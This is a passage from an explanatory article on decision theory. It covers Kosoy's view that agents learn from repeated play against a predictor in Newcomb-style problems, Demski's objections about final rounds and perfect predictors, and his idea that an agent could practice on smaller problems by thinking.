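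A commenter on Diffractor's series thought that what matters is whether Omega really hadn't done the calculation beforehand and would really have paid, not how difficult the calculation is. If Omega already knew that the digit was even, it risked nothing by offering to pay if the digit was odd. Both conditions are necessary for the agent to pay, but they aren't sufficient in the case of the third digit. An agent that has known that digit since childhood would still need some reason to choose as it would have before learning it.

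### Learning from repeated play

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, doubts that an agent needs a special stage for choosing policies. She argued in a forum exchange with Demski that any interesting agent starts out ignorant, so it has to learn how predictors respond to it, which it can do only over many rounds.

Her model of ASP shows how this could work. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate the agent. It succeeds unless the agent runs a program that takes too much computation to simulate, in which case the predictor may assume that the agent will two-box. The agent can then learn a partial hypothesis that if it runs no such programs and one-boxes, the box will be full. This guarantees $1,000,000 a round. The agent might also learn exactly how the prediction depends on its state, but that hypothesis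 doesn't specify what the state will be, so it guarantees only $1,000. An agent that acts on the best guarantee learns to one-box and not to calculate the prediction.

Kosoy later developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents in worlds too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, she said that it "basically solves" Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the other problems that led people to UDT, and that nobody had fully formalized UDT. She had been more cautious about counterfactual mugging in the exchange with Demski, because an agent would struggle to learn from experience that Omega rewards it for what it would have done.

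Demski's main objection concerned agents that don't expect many more rounds. On the last round, the agent has nothing to gain from teaching the predictor, so it two-boxes. A predictor that expects this leaves the box empty, and the argument then applies to the round before. An agent that cares little about the future behaves the same way. Kosoy answered that if the predictor's first guess is fixed, such an agent is right to two-box, because it prefers the extra $1,000 now.

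With the usual payoffs, few agents would be that impatient. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round, which is worthwhile only if the agent values the next round at less than a thousandth of the present one. Two better objections are the last round, when there is no later prediction to influence, and a predictor that is right from the beginning because it has the agent's source code and has studied similar agents. Demski thought that an agent facing such a predictor could still regret two-boxing. Kosoy asked how the agent would know that the predictor was right if it had never seen it play. She said that if the agent had learned this from meeting many other predictors, it would still have learned from repeated play. She added that a much more powerful agent could work out the prediction and do the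 opposite. Demski agreed that it could, but saw no reason why it would want to.

He suggested that the agent could practice by thinking. Before turning to the real problem, it would spend part of its time on smaller problems of the same kind and notice that deciding early gives better results in some of them. If it noticed too late, the best it could do would be to two-box. Such an agent would learn when to commit instead of relying on a programmer to choose f, but it would have to learn this before it worked out from its practice what the predictor was going to do.
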